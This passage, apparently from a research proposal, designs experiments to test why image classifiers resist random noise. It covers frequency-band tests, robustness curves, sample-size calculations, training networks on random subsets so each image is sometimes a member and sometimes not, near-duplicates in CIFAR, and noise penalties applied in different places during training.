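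The tests should also split the noise by spatial frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered Gaussian noise to keep only low or only high frequencies and rescaled it to a fixed length. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones. Sensitivity by frequency also varies with the dataset. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low- and high-frequency noise, while a network trained on photographs of house numbers was sensitive only to low frequencies.

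A network that ignores fine detail everywhere would respond weakly to high-frequency noise, whether the noise is added to photographs or to static. Its behavior at high frequencies would fit global smoothness, even if its response to lower-frequency noise differed greatly between photographs and static. Averaging over all frequencies could hide both patterns.

Splitting the noise also allows a sharper test of the geometric explanation. Suppose the noise has length L and lies in a band with k dimensions, and let c² be the share of the squared gradient of the logit gap that falls in this band. For a flat boundary at distance r, the label flips with probability

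Φ(−r√k/(cL))

The lowest band that Yin and colleagues used covers 9 frequency components in each of 3 colour channels, so k is 27. With a margin of 0.5 and noise of length 5, white noise almost never flips the label. If the lowest band contains 10% of the squared gradient, noise of the same length confined to that band flips the label 5% of the time. An experimenter can measure r and c at each image and predict the flip rate in every band without fitting anything.

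### Robustness curves

A graph of the damage against the noise level σ is more informative than a result at a single σ. Levene and Harris (2026) define such a graph, the robustness curve, in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. For a classifier, they measure error as the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. At each σ they add noise repeatedly, find the error that 95% of the repetitions stay below, and divide it by the error on clean inputs. They then fit an S-shaped Gompertz curve and mark its "knee", where it bends most sharply before its steepest part.

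For a network tested on 1,000 MNIST digits, the error doubled at σ = 0.15 and the knee came at σ = 0.19. Here σ is in units of each pixel's standard deviation, so pixels that are always blank receive no noise. Levene and Harris tested the method on MNIST and four tables of numerical data, but not on photographs.

For natural images, the test should plot the share of predicted labels that noise changes against σ, instead of dividing the noisy error by the clean error. Dividing would make training images look fragile simply because the network fits them so well. If the clean error is 0.0001 on training images and 0.03 on held-out images, noise that adds 0.01 to both multiplies the first error by 101 and the second by only 1.3. Blends and static also have no correct label, so the test should compare each noisy prediction with the network's own clean prediction. Each kind of point gets one curve,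 with a 95% bound.

Levene and Harris also reduce each curve to a robustness index, which would be risky to use here because it does not account for the height of the curve. By this index, their most robust dataset is one where, according to the fitted curve, noise of σ = 1 multiplies the error by about 93. A heart disease dataset ranks well below it, although the same noise less than doubles the error there. It would be better to report the curves themselves.

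### How many images

Noise flips few labels at the levels that classifiers usually withstand, so small experiments can easily miss a difference. Suppose the true flip rates are p₁ = 2% for training images and p₂ = 3% for held-out images. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

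images. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487, and dividing by 0.01² gives 487. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,800 images per group. With 1,000 images per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 30%.

This calculation assumes one noisy copy per image. More copies give a better estimate of each image's flip rate, but they can't replace more images. In the extreme case where 2% of the images flip under every draw of the noise and the rest never flip, additional copies add no information.

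Smaller differences require far more images. Telling 2% from 2.1% would take about 315,000 images per group, over five times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. With a full-size training set, the effect of membership may well be this small, since Sutton and colleagues found nearly equal flip rates for training and test images. Detecting or ruling out such a small effect requires a design that uses each image more than once.

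### The same image in and out of training

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. Every image was therefore a member for some networks and a non-member for others. Their measure of memorisation is the share of member networks that label an image correctly minus the share of non-member networks that do. The same design can measure noise resistance:

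A(x, σ) = flip rate of image x in non-member networks − flip rate of x in member networks

A positive value means that training on an image protects it from noise.

Comparing each image with itself removes differences in difficulty between images. A random split makes training and held-out images equally difficult on average, but experimenters usually count flips only on images the network labels correctly. This drops many of the harder held-out images but keeps equally hard training images, so the remaining held-out images are easier and may look more robust than they should. Even the subset design has this problem if each network contributes only the images it labels correctly. The main analysis should therefore use images that nearly all the networks label correctly, whether or not they trained on them.

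Enough images would remain. Feldman and Zhang found memorisation of at least 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, and of at least 0.3 for about 32% of ImageNet. They published these values, so an experimenter can select suitable images in advance. It would be worth analysing the strongly memorised images separately, because any protection that comes from being in the training set should be largest for them.

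Twenty networks would be enough for this experiment because it only needs an average over all images. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet because they wanted a reliable value for every single image. With 20 networks, each CIFAR-10 image is a member of the training set for about 14 and a non-member for about 6. This gives about 700,000 member observations and 300,000 non-member ones, which are roughly as informative as two equal groups of 420,000 and enough to distinguish 2% from 2.1%. The observations are not fully independent, but each image appears on both sides of the comparison, which should usually make the comparison more precise.

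Retraining only a network's last layer on each subset of images would ruin the experiment if the earlier layers had already learned from every image, because there would be no true non-members. Feldman and Zhang tried this with a single network trained on all the images. It was 720 times as fast, but the number of CIFAR-100 images with memorisation above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. Starting from a network pretrained on the images under study would cause the same problem.

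The subset size should also vary, for example from 10% to 90% of the data. The attacks that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested became less accurate as training sets grew, but those accuracy figures reflect both margins and misclassified images. The trend in A across subset sizes would show directly whether the protection disappears with more data.

### Near-duplicates

Some CIFAR test images are near-copies of training images. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a network's internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and an annotator then inspected the closest pairs. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set. Most were the same photograph with a shift, a change of scale or different colours. On these images, a ResNet-110 had error rates of 0% for CIFAR-10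 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets.

A held-out image with such a twin counts as a non-member, but it lies close to a training example. Under the near-example account, it could therefore resist noise as well as a member does. If every such image did, a true difference of 1 percentage point between members and non-members would be measured as 0.97 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. This is a minor problem for averages, but it could matter a great deal for the rare images that networks memorise most.

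Barz and Denzler made cleaned test sets, called ciFAIR, that replace the duplicates with new images. These solve the problem when comparing training images with test images, but not in the subset design, where members and non-members both come from the original training set. Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within that set, so the experimenter would have to.

An automatic filter could do most of the searching for near-duplicates. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes one for the collection that the CIFAR images come from. It removes any image less than 3.0 units from a CIFAR test image, and somewhat more distant ones if two measures of visual similarity also indicate a match. An image within 3.0 units of a training example is closer to it than the example's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports near-duplicates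 in ImageNet too, although removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed accuracy in its experiments.

Experimenters can also use near-duplicates to compare an image's flip rate when the training set contains the image, its near-duplicate but not the image, or neither. If training on the near-duplicate lowers the flip rate almost as much as training on the image itself, the resistance to noise covers a neighbourhood of the training example, as the near-example account requires.

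Removing twins would still leave some held-out images dependent on single training examples. Feldman and Zhang found 888 CIFAR-100 test images whose chance of being labeled correctly depended noticeably on particular training images, and 774 of them depended on just one. The strongest links were mostly between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but many weaker links were between different photographs that merely looked alike.

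### Training against noise in two places

The remaining experiment tests the causal claim. It adds the same penalty to the training loss in two groups of networks:

penalty = λ ‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖² / V

Here f is the vector of logits, ξ is Gaussian noise, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and V is the mean squared difference between the logits of two training images. Dividing by V prevents a network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking all its logits. In one group, x is always a training image. In the other, x is a random input, white noise half the time and spectrum noise the other half. The penalty needs no label, so the second group, unlike the networks of Fan and Yezzi, learns to ignore noise added to static without also learning to recognise static as a separate class.

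The experimenter can choose the noise strength as Yin and colleagues did for noise augmentation, by drawing σ at random for each batch of images, between 0 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 or between 0 and 0.4 for ImageNet. A control group uses the same amount of extra computation on clean images. The experimenter compares networks in sets of three, one from each group. All three start from the same weights and receive the same clean images in the same order, so most of the chance variation cancels out of the comparison.

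Two penalties with equal budgets may not reduce sensitivity equally. Reducing it around static could be easy because the ordinary loss does not constrain the network there, while near photographs the network must still tell classes apart. The experimenter should therefore report how much each penalty lowered sensitivity where it was applied, and also compare networks in which the two reductions are about equal.

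After training, the experimenter would take the measurements at the five kinds of point on every network. This would show whether a penalty affects a network only near the points where it was applied. If a penalty applied near photographs also makes the network less sensitive at static, the network has probably learned a general filter, such as ignoring fine detail.

The two penalties test only the effect of extra insensitivity. A fourth group could test whether ordinary networks depend on the insensitivity they already have. Its penalty would apply whenever the scaled noise response near training images fell below, say, five times the control group's value. Labels might remain stable, since a fivefold increase in G_f barely changed the flip rate in the earlier two-class calculation. If labels are about as stable in these networks as in the controls, low sensitivity near the training examples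 cannot explain why ordinary networks resist noise at those levels.

The number of networks matters as well as the number of images, because the question is about a training method. If the difference between paired networks typically varies by 1 percentage point from pair to pair, detecting an average difference of 1 point takes about ten pairs.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Five kinds of point | Same image in and out of training | Penalty in two places |
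|---|---|---|---|
| Near-example account | Noise moves the logits least at training images and clearly more at held-out images and static | Labels flip much less often in member networks | The penalty near images reduces flips, mainly on training images; the penalty at random inputs does not |
| Distribution-level version | The response is equally weak at training and held-out images, and stronger at static | Little or no difference | The penalty near images helps training and held-out images equally; the penalty at random inputs does little |
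| Global smoothness | The response is about the same at all five | Little or no difference | Both penalties reduce flips on photographs |
| Geometric explanation | Flip rates follow the margin at all five | Any difference disappears at equal margin | Any change in flips matches the change in margins |

The near-example account fails as the main explanation if membership in the training set barely matters. A statistically insignificant difference would not establish this, since a small experiment can produce one even when membership matters. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as negligible, for example a tenth of the flip rate, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. The account's causal claim fails if the networks with raised sensitivity keep their labels under noise as well as the controls do.

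The distribution-level version is wrong if images keep their labels under noise far better when they are in the training set than when they are left out of it. It is also wrong if the classifier responds to noise as strongly at held-out photographs as at static. Global smoothness is refuted if the response is several times stronger at static than at photographs, on the same scale and in most frequency bands. The geometric explanation fails if flip rates at equal margin differ substantially between kinds of point, or if the flat-boundary formula's predictions are far from the flip rates in separate frequency bands.

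The geometric explanation and one of the others can both be right if training produces larger margins at photographs than at static. The subset experiment would then show how much of the difference depends on individual examples. Suppose adding noise changes the label of 2.0% of images in networks trained on them, 2.2% of the same images in networks not trained on them, and 10% of static inputs. Training on those particular images would then account for 0.2 of the 8 percentage points between training images and static.
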